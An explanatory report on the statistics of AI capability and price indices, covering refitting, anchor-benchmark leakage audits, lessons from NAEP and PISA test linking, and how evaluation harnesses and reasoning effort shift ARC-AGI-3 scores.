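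Designers could make the bias measurable by setting aside a random sample of the candidate questions before filtering them. If X and Y both score 50% on the sample but 18% and 31% on the finished test, the filter caused the 0.7-logit gap between them, and the builder can correct for it.

A version of the circularity test also works for benchmarks. Suppose test B is estimated to be 3.4 logits harder than test A, and test C 2.5 logits harder than B, which makes C 5.9 logits harder than A. If a direct estimate from models that took both A and C is 5.3, the two results differ by 0.6 logits. With independent random errors of 0.2 in each of the three links, a typical gap would be 0.35, so 0.6 is suspicious but not conclusive.

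The loop can detect only part of a selection bias. If designers filtered B and C equally strictly, the route through B contains two biases and the direct link from A to C contains one, so the gap between them equals only one bias. The direct link is also often imprecise, because models that can solve any of C tend to score near the ceiling on A.

### Why refitting changes old values

Unlike chaining, refitting reduces selection bias. When a test first appears, its estimated difficulty depends heavily on the models its designers used to filter it. Over the following year, other models take both this test and some older ones. A joint fit uses their scores to move the estimate towards the true difficulty, while a chained series keeps the launch-day estimate. As the estimate falls, so do the index values of models that scored well on the test. The most recent part of the index, which readers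 care about most, is therefore likely to change the most.

Comparing values from different refits is a mistake. Suppose the March edition of an index puts model P at 150. In September, a refit lowers P and other recent models by 3 points, and a new model, Q, enters at 156. Subtracting P's March value from Q's September value gives a gain of 6 points, but the September edition shows a gain of 9. Anthropic refits its own version of the ECI, the AECI, for each report, so readers comparing an old model with a new one should take both values from the same report.

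A model's value can also change just because the scale changes. GPT-5, for example, has a value of 2.65 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and 150 on the ECI.

Readers can compare the gaps between models to tell whether a refit changed only the scale or also the estimates. On the older scale, Claude 2.0 was at 1.40, GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-4o at 1.77, so the second gap was 0.85 times the first. Shifting or stretching the scale changes all three values but leaves that ratio at 0.85. If the ratio changes, the refit has changed the estimate for at least one of the models.

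### A change of source that looked like progress

New data can also introduce an error at the end of a series. The first version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that, at constant quality, the price of AI services fell by 0.73 a year in logarithms, or about 52%, between January 2025 and August 2026. The corrected version ends in July 2026 and gives a fall of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%.

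The two rates together imply that the index fell by roughly a third in August alone. But the 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero. The source of the prices changed in August, from archived web pages to a live collection that reached many listings the archive had never captured. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared from the data in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new.

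The study fixed a rule in advance for deciding whether to keep August, based on how much of the fall came from models that were new to the data but not newly released. Those models accounted for only 12% of the fall, so under the rule August stayed in. This was the wrong check because nearly all the listings had changed at once, and the author overruled it after seeing the August result. Dropping data at that stage can be a way to hide an unwelcome finding, so the corrected version also reports the outcome under the original rule and the rate with August included.

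A capability index runs the same risk if, for example, its older scores come from independent testers and its newest ones from developers' announcements. The builder can check by comparing scores for models that both sources cover. If the scores agree, the builder can join the sources. Otherwise, the builder needs to estimate the difference before adding models that only the new source covers.

### A publication routine

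The index can have both a frozen series and a refitted one, so the maintainer does not have to choose between chaining and refitting. The frozen series keeps each model's first published value. To add new models, the maintainer refits the whole index, matches the new fit to the frozen series over all the models the two have in common, and adds only the new models' values to the frozen series. This resembles the mean splice used in price indexes.

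In the earlier example, the refit lowered the older models by 3 points, so the matching adds 3 points to Q.

| Model | Frozen series | March refit | September refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 150 | 150 | 147 |
| Q | 159 | – | 156 |

Both series show a gain of 9 points, but if the September refit corrected a real error, the frozen series will keep that error in its level. A growing gap between the two series is a sign of drift. The frozen series suits rules and bets that name a particular value, such as "the first model above 160", because nobody can change the outcome later. The latest refit is usually better for studying the pace of progress.

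Each refit should appear as a dated vintage, with its scores, list of benchmarks, reference models and code. *The Price of Intelligence* is a good example. Its data and code have a version number and a permanent archive, each analysis file includes a digital fingerprint of its inputs, and a public log lists every departure from the original plan. Without such records, nobody could later work out why the rate went from 0.73 to 0.51.

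The maintainer can also announce revisions in advance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the US chained consumer price index in preliminary form, revises it after three, six and nine months, and makes it final after twelve. A capability index could similarly mark a new model's value as provisional for its first year, while testers fill in missing scores, and then make it final.

Each new vintage should include an explanation of why the old values changed. The maintainer can refit in stages, adding first the new scores for existing tests, then the new tests, and finally any change of method, and record how much the values change at each stage. If a model's index value falls from 150 to 148.9, for example, new scores might contribute +0.4, new tests −1.2 and the new method −0.3. These contributions depend on the order of the stages, so the order should stay the same from one vintage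 to the next.

Using the index to test a forecasting method requires another kind of refit, based only on the data available at the time of the forecast. To test how well the index would have predicted 2026, a forecaster would fit it only to scores published by the end of 2025. Selecting models by release date would let in later scores, because testers often run old models on new benchmarks. The dataset therefore has to record when each score was published. It also has to keep scores that were later corrected or withdrawn, since a forecaster in 2025 would have used them.

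The maintainer should also announce a test's retirement in advance, so that testers have time to run current models on both the old test and its replacement, including some models that the new test's designers did not use as a filter. The notice should give the last date for new scores and show how the index changes when refitted without the retiring test. If the refit moves recent models by several points, the replacement needs more link models before the old test is retired.

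## Checking the benchmarks that join old and new models

An anchor benchmark is one that both older and newer models have taken, so its scores determine how far apart the index places the two groups. If the anchor becomes easier only for newer models, for example because its questions have leaked into their training data, the index overstates progress. The error also affects the index scores of models that never took the anchor.

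Suppose an anchor has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a new model has a true capability of 2. The model should score 88%, but it has seen some of the questions and scores 95%, which raises its estimated capability to 2.94. It then scores 50% on a new benchmark, so the benchmark gets a difficulty of 2.94 instead of 2. A later model, trained on no leaked questions, scores 73% on the new benchmark. That is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, so the model enters the index at 3.94 instead of 3.

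Using several anchors reduces the error if only one has leaked, but helps much less if most of them have. This is a risk because the older public tests have been online for years. The ECI has no designated anchors, but the benchmarks that older and newer models share serve the same purpose in its joint fit, so they need the same checks.

### Ten anchors and how they hold the scale

*The Price of Intelligence* uses a two-stage fit, called fixed-parameter equating, that explicitly depends on ten anchor benchmarks. The first stage estimates the anchors' difficulties and slopes from the scores of 480 models. The second stage keeps those values fixed while placing the other 54 benchmarks.

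The paper's minimum for an anchor was ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024, and five of the ten anchors had only ten or eleven on one side. Raising the minimum to 20 would leave four anchors.

The paper's other condition, a standard deviation of at least 0.10 among the later scores, is calculated from all later models' scores, not just those of the best models. HellaSwag, a 2019 test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, qualified with a standard deviation of 0.129 across ten later scores. By the paper's measure, it had saturated in 2023, when at least half of the top tenth of models scored within five points of the maximum. HellaSwag can still help place weaker models but is of little use at the frontier.

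Developers reported 40% of the anchor scores, compared with 19% of the scores on the other benchmarks.

### How a leak shows in the scores

Exam researchers use the term differential functioning for a test that is easier for one group than for another group of equal ability. Here the groups are older and newer models. Suppose other benchmarks place a large model from 2023 and a small one from 2026 at the same capability of 1. Each should score 73% on the anchor in the earlier example. If the older model scores 73% and the newer one 85%, the anchor is 0.73 logits easier for the newer model.

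To look for this across many models, the analyst adds a term to the usual equation:

logit(score) = α × (C − D − γ × g)

Here g is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones, and γ is the change in the benchmark's difficulty for the newer group (−0.73 in the example). The analyst fits the equation with and without γ and flags the benchmark if including γ improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

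A score ceiling can cause a false alarm because newer models are stronger on average, and more of them score near the maximum, where the fitted curve may have the wrong shape. The audit in *The Price of Intelligence* therefore lets the curve bend before it adds γ. For ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events, allowing the bend raised the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) from below 0.001 to 0.89.

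The method compares each benchmark with the others, so it can miss leaks that affect many of them. If leaks raised newer models' scores equally on every benchmark, the models' estimated capabilities would rise and no benchmark would stand out. If most benchmarks had leaked, one that hadn't might look like the outlier.

### What the audit found

The paper's author registered the audit plan publicly before fitting the scale. The main test splits models at the benchmark's release date, since a model released earlier could hardly have trained on it. The test needs a reasonable number of models on both sides of that date, and seven of the ten anchors are too old to have enough earlier models. For example, all 215 MMLU scores available for the test come from models released after MMLU. A second test, which groups models by calendar year of release, could be used on nine anchors.

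In the table, "early" scores come from models released before July 2024, and a dash means there were too few models for the test. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI, and MATH Level 5 contains hard competition problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete.

| Anchor | Released | Early scores | Later scores | Main source of scores | Split at benchmark's release | Split by model's year |
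|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 2018 | 123 | 10 | Developers | – | Flagged |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 97 | 10 | Developers | – | Flagged |
| WinoGrande | 2019 | 126 | 11 | Developers | – | Flagged |
| MMLU | 2020 | 177 | 38 | Developers | – | Flagged |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 146 | 16 | Developers | – | Flagged |
| MATH Level 5 | 2021 | 34 | 74 | Epoch AI | – | Not flagged |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 38 | 217 | Epoch AI | – | Flagged |
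| OTIS Mock AIME | 2024 | 21 | 209 | Epoch AI | Flagged | Not flagged |
| WeirdML | 2025 | 10 | 151 | Third party | Flagged | Not flagged |
| METR time horizons | 2025 | 11 | 38 | Third party | Flagged | – |

The second test flagged six of the nine anchors it covered, and the main test flagged all three it could be applied to. MATH Level 5 is the only anchor that neither test flagged. Chance is a poor explanation for the second test's six flags, because each has a p-value of 0.0011 or less. With nine tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect fewer than one false flag.

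Leaked questions would explain these results, but the author cautions that models from different years differ in more than their exposure to the benchmarks. For example, the three anchors flagged by the main test came out between December 2024 and March 2025, soon after the first reasoning models, so splitting models at those dates also partly separates models that reason at length from models that don't. The OTIS Mock AIME flag appears only when the curve is allowed to bend, so it may depend on the curve's exact shape.

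The six other flags may also have an innocent explanation, such as a change in how developers run old tests or in which results they publish. Five of those anchors consist mainly of developers' own scores, while none of the three unflagged ones does. This explanation works less well for GPQA Diamond, where most scores come from Epoch AI's own runs. The paper gives only p-values for these tests, which don't show how large each shift was or whether it favoured the newer models.

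The audit's other checks gave mixed results. The scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, but this is weak support because both use scores from Epoch AI's database. The author says that almost any competent measure would pass such a check. The benchmarks had too few models in common to test whether a single number is enough to describe capability. The scale is least precise for weak models, with a median standard error of 0.187 in the bottom fifth and 0.084 in the top fifth, mainly because testers run the leading models on more benchmarks. The author had expected the scale to be less certain at the frontier.

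A stricter check used individual answers, which were available for five benchmarks. The author fitted a separate latent ability model to the questions in each benchmark and compared the resulting ranking of AI models with the main scale.

| Benchmark | Models | Usable questions | Rank correlation with main scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 78 | 0.806 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual questions) | 13 | 887 | 0.731 |
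| SWE-bench Verified | 30 | 358 | 0.728 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 10 | 11 | 0.564 |
| Chess puzzles | 20 | 79 | 0.098 |

The median is 0.728, well below the agreement with the ECI. Some of the disagreement comes from having too little data, since OTIS Mock AIME had only eleven usable questions. The 20 models with chess results were also close in capability, which makes any ranking of them unreliable, so the chess figure of 0.098 may not mean that chess is a largely separate skill.

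### The same order with different distances

The author then refitted the scale without the six anchors flagged by the second test. The order of the 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But a rank correlation doesn't measure changes in the distances between models, as these invented values show.

| Model | Capability, all anchors | Capability, suspect anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
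| P (2023) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Q (2024) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| R (2025) | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is exactly 1. But from one year to the next, progress doubled in the first column and halved in the second. Someone could use either scale to choose the best model, but would reach opposite conclusions about whether AI is speeding up depending on which scale they used.

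Much of the research that uses capability indices depends on the distances between models' scores. *Frontier Lag*, for instance, found that the median academic evaluation tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time. Refitting the index could change that figure substantially even if every model's rank stayed the same.

In the actual refit, a given difference in capability went with a much smaller difference in price, a sign that the spacing had changed. This lowered the paper's estimate of how fast AI prices were falling. The estimate of average progress changed less: between January 2025 and July 2026, the mean capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six. This is reassuring about the recent trend, but it does not test the distance back to the models of 2023, because the whole period falls after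 July 2024.

Dropping the six suspect anchors also removed 707 of the 783 anchor scores from models released before July 2024. With fewer early scores linking old and new models, the spacing could change even if none of the tests had leaked. One way to separate the effect of leakage from the effect of losing data would be to keep all ten anchors, delete 707 early scores at random, and see whether the spacing changes as much. The author also notes that the refit can't confirm the audit's flags were right, because the audit chose which anchors to remove.

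### Tests that developers optimise for

Ho and colleagues also tested whether models look more capable on well-known benchmarks than on others, as they would if developers tuned their models to those benchmarks or published only flattering results. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They estimated models' capabilities from nine such benchmarks and, separately, from ten that none of the eight had reported. To put the two estimates on one scale, they included one benchmark in both fits, and they repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the shared one.

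Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. That is about 3 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues also divided the benchmarks at random. Depending on the shared benchmark, between 10% and 37% of the random divisions gave a difference at least as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

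This does not contradict the audit, because the two studies tested different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. The six anchors that the audit's second test flagged all date from before 2024. They also appear on the paper's list of optimized-for benchmarks, so the date limit removed the tests that developers had had the most time to train on.

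The studies also measured different things. The audit tests whether one benchmark changed between groups of models, whereas the optimized-for comparison averages over many benchmarks and all the models. If one test had become easier for newer models and another harder, the average could hide both changes. Publishing a score is also only a rough sign of optimisation, since a public benchmark that no developer reports can still end up in training data. With 19 benchmarks, a real effect of 0.12 units could easily fail to reach significance. The comparison's result is evidence against a very large bias on recent tests, but it provides little evidence that the older tests connecting 2023 to 2026 are unbiased.

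### The reading test that seemed to show a collapse

An anchor can also fail without any leak. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tracked the reading of American schoolchildren since 1971, partly by reusing questions. Its 1986 results suggested a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the assessment itself, but could not estimate their effect from the existing data.

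*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an expert panel reached a similar view. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked pupils more background questions, and the panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker readers. It also suspected that the 1984 results had been unusually high. One of its 15 members, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, disagreed and argued that the fall was real, pointing to a shift away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman replied that curriculum changes "just don't happen that fast".

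NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to find out whether the 1986 results were genuine. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) reports in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that they found reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent collapse probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The analysts advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and NAEP never reported the 1986 results as part of the trend.

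The old questions had changed in difficulty even though their wording had stayed the same. The same can happen with AI benchmarks, because their difficulty also depends on context, including the prompt, the tools and the time allowed for reasoning.

NAEP now repeats blocks of questions intact. When it has to change the design, it runs a bridge study, in which similar groups of pupils take the old and new versions. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, recommended the same caution for PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. PISA's reading trend from 2000 onwards was based on 28 of the original 141 questions, while NAEP's 2005 and 2007 reading tests had 77% of their blocks in common. Large swings between rounds were somewhat more common in PISA reading than in NAEP. The reviewers did not settle whether the small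 number of shared questions was the cause, and they knew of no research showing how many are enough, but they advised using more and making sure they cover the whole subject.

A faulty link may be impossible to repair afterwards. In Florida's 2006 reading test for third-graders, the anchor questions had moved to different positions. The Buros Institute, which the state hired to review the problem, found no suitable formula for correcting the scores and advised against trying.

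PISA also publishes an estimate of how uncertain its links are. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives a link error of 4.04 points for reading between 2000 and 2018. Analysts have to judge a country's change over that period against this error as well as sampling error. A capability index could include a similar error estimate for the distance between two generations of models.

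### Checks to make before trusting an anchor

- Use several anchors that differ in subject, format and age, and publish the number of early and late scores for each one. At least some anchors should have scores from independent testers in both eras, because a set of anchors that all rely on developers' figures can go wrong in the same way.

- Compare each public anchor with private or newly written questions of the same kind. Suppose an older open-weights model scores 60% on both sets, so they are about equally hard, while a new model scores 90% on the public questions and 80% on the fresh ones. The public test is then about 0.8 logits too easy for the new model. Unlike a comparison of release years, this holds the model fixed, so a general difference between older and newer models can't explain the gap.

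- Test every anchor for differential functioning, and report the size and direction of any shift along with its p-value. A flag is a reason to look for a cause, such as a leak or a new test setup, before removing the anchor.

- Refit the index without each anchor in turn, then without whole groups, such as all the anchors with mainly developer-reported scores. For comparison, delete the same number of scores at random, to see how much of the change comes simply from having less data.

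- Compare distances between models in each refit as well as their order, using the ratio of the later gap to the earlier one among three models from different years. If the ratio is 2.0 with all the anchors but ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 across the refits, the index can't show whether progress sped up, even if every refit ranks the models identically.

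## Adjusting for changes in test conditions and in quality

An anchor benchmark that passes every check can still mislead if testers change how they run it. A score depends on the model, the exact version of the test, and how much help the model gets while taking it. Price statisticians have a similar problem when a shop replaces a laptop with a better, more expensive one. They have to decide how much of the price difference is inflation, which they call quality adjustment.

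### How statisticians handle a replaced product

Suppose a shop sells a laptop for €800 in May and no longer sells it in June. The shop's newer model, which has more memory, costs €890 in May and €900 in June. Prices of other laptops rise by 1%.

| Method | Calculation | Price change in June |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 900 / 800 | +12.5% |
| Overlap | 900 / 890 | +1.1% |
| Imputation | The rise for other laptops | +1.0% |
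| Matched models | Average over laptops on sale in both months | About +1% |
| Hedonic regression | 900 / (800 + 60) | +4.7% |

Direct comparison treats the two laptops as the same product, so it counts the extra memory as inflation. The overlap method assumes that the €90 gap in May reflects only quality. If the shop was clearing the old laptop at a discount, the gap overstates the difference in quality, and the discount stays in the index permanently. Imputation assumes that the old laptop's price would have moved like the others, so it misses any price rise that manufacturers introduce with a new model.

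A matched-model index tracks each product's price separately and excludes a new product until its second month. If a much better laptop enters at the old one's price, the index therefore does not reflect the improvement.

Hedonic regression uses the prices of many laptops to estimate what buyers pay for each feature. The statistician then adds or subtracts the value of the change in quality, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Quality Adjustment in the CPI*. In the example, the regression values the extra memory at €60. The method's weakness is that it misses features nobody recorded, such as a better screen, so the index counts their value as a price change.

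Matching is the main method in official statistics, but the IMF warns that it works badly for products whose models change quickly, such as laptops, and AI models change even faster. Failing to replace old laptop models leaves a small and unrepresentative sample, while constantly linking in new ones biases the index.

### When the test changes

The builder of a capability index has to remove the effect of everything other than capability on a score, starting with changes to the test. This differs from a price index, where the statistician removes differences in quality to isolate the price.

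A corrected answer key is the easiest change to adjust for. Suppose five of a test's 100 answers were wrong. An older model scored 85% under the old key, and a new model scores 89% under the corrected one. If re-marking the older model's answers with the corrected key also gives 89%, the new model did no better on the test. Re-marking requires no new runs, but the older model's answers must have been saved.

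If the results for each question survive, the index builder can recompute every old score on a harder subset of an old test. Otherwise, the builder should treat the subset as a new benchmark and link it to the full test through models that have scores on both. New versions with new questions always need such a link.

Different sets of questions can also share a name. ARC-AGI-3 has a public set of games, which anyone can play, and a semi-private set for official scores. With the same setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. A series that switched from public to semi-private scores would show a fall of 0.6 logits even if the model had not changed. Adding 0.6 logits to every later score would not correct this well, since the gap is probably larger for systems whose builders practised on the public games.

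### When the conditions change

Test conditions include how long the model may reason, how much text it may produce, which tools it can use, and which harness it runs in. The harness is the software around the model that controls what information carries over from one step to the next.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from brief notes and a partial record of its moves. OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation. The score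 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much higher score with the same model. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. If a game's score was below 80, they reran the game at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

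| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, older messages summarised | 38.3% |
| Harness by Zeng and colleagues | 95.4% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 4.9 logits, even though both use the same model with unchanged weights. Some of the difference may come from the second attempts and from designing the harness with these games in mind, so the gain on unseen games could be smaller.

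### GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now tests some models with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models, so the model keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard one. Its predecessor showed a similar gap.

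| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

An index that used the standard score for GPT-6 Astra and the adapted score for GPT-6.2 Astra would record a rise of 37.3 percentage points in two and a half months. Only 7.6 of those points come from the newer model, and the other 29.7 from the change of harness.

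The error is worse in logits. If we replace 100% with 99.9%, as the ECI does, the apparent gain is 6.39 logits, of which 0.34 comes from the model and 6.05 from the harness. The adapted scores alone would show no gain, because both are at the ceiling. Treating an ARC-AGI-3 score as a success rate is a simplification, since the score compares a model's number of moves with people's.

This mistake is easy to make with published data. ARC Prize's *Results* table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first is a standard score and the second matches the adapted score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected on the same grounds to how OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra.

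The adapter helps some models much more than others, so a single estimate of its value can't be subtracted from every adapted score, as a price statistician might try to do. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with the adapter, a gain of 3.7 logits. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 1.4 logits on the public games from keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages.

Even the ranking changes with the harness. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. In the ARC Prize table, which presumably uses adapted scores for both, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7%.

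The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings on the semi-private games and published the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard (rounded) | Cost, adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
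| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the standard harness, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, while with the adapter it is always above 96%. The effort label is also a bad guide to resources used, since the run at maximum effort was the cheapest with either harness. Every run with the adapter cost less than every run with the standard harness.

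### Which conditions an index should use

Holding the conditions fixed is the natural choice for measuring progress between models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize, responding to OpenAI's July results, said a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the benchmark's games with the minimal harness.

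OpenAI replies that testers should use the settings its customers use. A fixed harness can also become unfair to newer models. If developers train new models to rely on their own earlier reasoning, a harness that discards that reasoning will handicap those models more than old ones, and the index will understate progress.

Another option is to report the best score anyone has achieved with each model. This suits readers who want to know what people can do with AI today, but it measures the model and its tools together. It also tends to exaggerate progress, because engineers rarely go back and build better harnesses for old models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 13.3% with one harness and 95.4% with a better one. If only the first score were available, a new model's 95% would look like a breakthrough. An index of best scores therefore needs reruns of some old models with the newest harness.

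The best option for a long-run index is to publish both series, each with its cost. ARC Prize has said it will report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, clearly labeled. A spending limit makes the comparison more exact. With a limit of $20,000 per run, GPT-6 Astra's best adapted score would still be 99.9%, while none of its standard runs would qualify. But a fixed sum buys more computation as prices fall, so the record should include the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as well as dollars.

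In a joint fit, the builder can enter the two harnesses as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, and cap their combined weight so that ARC-AGI-3 does not count twice. Models scored on both harnesses link the two. That link is weak for now because most of the adapted scores are near 100%. If the adapter helps one developer's models more than another's, the difference will appear as scatter around the curve, and the fit won't correct it.

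Broader indices need the same care with effort settings. Mowshowitz notes that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting but tied with its rivals at a lower one.

### Capability as the quality measure in a price index

Hedonic regression can also use a capability index as an input. *The Price of Intelligence* treats capability as the quality of an AI service, much as a statistician treats memory as part of the quality of a laptop. It asks how fast the price of a given level of capability has fallen. The regression is:

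ln(price of listing e in month t) = α + β × (capability of e) + δ_t + error

A listing is one model offered by one provider, and its price is the posted price per million tokens. The price gradient, β, measures how much price rises with capability at a given time. The month effect, δ_t, measures how prices changed over time at constant capability.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a model sells for $4 in January. In July it still sells for $4, and so does a new model that is one unit more capable. A matched-model index shows no change. The hedonic index changes by 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 in logarithms, a fall of 39%, because the regression predicts a higher price for the more capable model.

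Each month, the study refits this equation to the latest 13 months and adds only the newest month's change to the series, so that β can vary over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. Matched-model methods gave a fall of 0.07 a year, or 7%.

The index fell entirely because better models were sold at similar prices. The change in the index equals the change in the average log price minus β times the change in average capability. The average log posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, or 0.97 a year. Multiplying this by the median β of 0.56 gives a quality gain worth about 0.55 a year, and the exact calculation, window by window, gives 0.58. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year (0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51).

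Most of the fall in the hedonic index came in jumps. February and September 2025 account for half of the total, and the cheap GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of September's fall. In each of the three largest monthly changes, listings with prices in both months moved the log index by at most 0.002 in either direction, so a matched-model index, which uses only those listings, misses the jumps. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the series in February 2025 instead of January lowers the rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43. The author therefore warns against using the rate as a forecast.

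The index covers posted prices for text and code, without discounts, and gives every listing the same importance regardless of sales.

### Errors in capability change the rate

The regression needs a capability value for each model, but these values are estimates. The study handles their errors in three ways:

- **Plausible values.** It draws 20 possible capabilities for each model, repeats the analysis with each set and combines the results. The draws use benchmark scores but no prices, so they blur the relation between price and capability and make β too small.
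- **Point estimates.** It treats each estimate as exact.
- **Regression calibration.** It moves each estimate towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month, and moves uncertain estimates further. An estimate one unit above that average stays at 0.94 if its standard error is 0.135, the median, and drops to 0.52 if its standard error is 0.5.

It also repeats the analysis without the six anchor benchmarks that its audit flagged for behaving differently across models' release years. The table shows the annual fall, in logs, with 95% intervals.

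| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The central estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89, equivalent to falls of 29% to 59% a year. All six are well above the matched-model rate, which is good evidence that matched models understate the fall. But two of the intervals include zero, and the author does not know which treatment of error is right. The author chose plausible values before seeing the results, so the headline figure is 0.51. It was 0.73 in the first version, before the correction for a change of data source.

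### Why a price index needs distances

Removing the six anchors barely changed the order of the models or their average gain in capability, but it lowered the price gradient from 1.00 to 0.48 with point estimates. An invented example with four models shows how this can happen.

| Model | Month | Price | Capability, scale 1 | Capability, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | $4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
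| C | 2 | $2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 2 | $4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Both scales rank the models in the order A, B, C, D, and on both the average capability rises by 1.5 units between the months. Within each month, one model costs twice as much as the other, a difference of 0.69 in log cost. The more expensive model is 0.7 units more capable on scale 1, so β is 0.69/0.7 = 0.99. On scale 2 it is 1.4 units more capable, so β is 0.69/1.4 = 0.50.

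Average prices do not change, so the index falls by β × 1.5. In logs, that is a fall of 1.49 (77%) on scale 1 and 0.74 (52%) on scale 2. The fall is larger on scale 1 because model C, which is half the price of B, is far better than B on that scale but only slightly better on scale 2. Knowing only the order of the models is not enough to choose between the two answers.

In the study, dropping the flagged anchors reduced the value of the quality gain to 47% of its former size with point estimates, 52% with regression calibration and 71% with plausible values. The reduction was smallest with plausible values because that treatment had already shrunk the steepest gradients. The resulting slowdown of 0.17 a year has an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so it could be due to chance under the headline method.

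The choice of anchors even determines whether stronger models appear to be getting cheaper or more expensive relative to basic ones. With all ten anchors and point estimates, the gradient fell from 1.24 in the earliest 13-month window to 0.63 in the latest, as if the premium for a stronger model had halved. Without the six flagged anchors, it rose from 0.27 to 0.49.

### The price of a completed task

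The cost of finishing a job can rise even as the price per token falls, if newer models write more before they answer. The harness also affects this cost. On the games and effort settings that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, which roughly halves the cost of a game if the average price per token stays the same.

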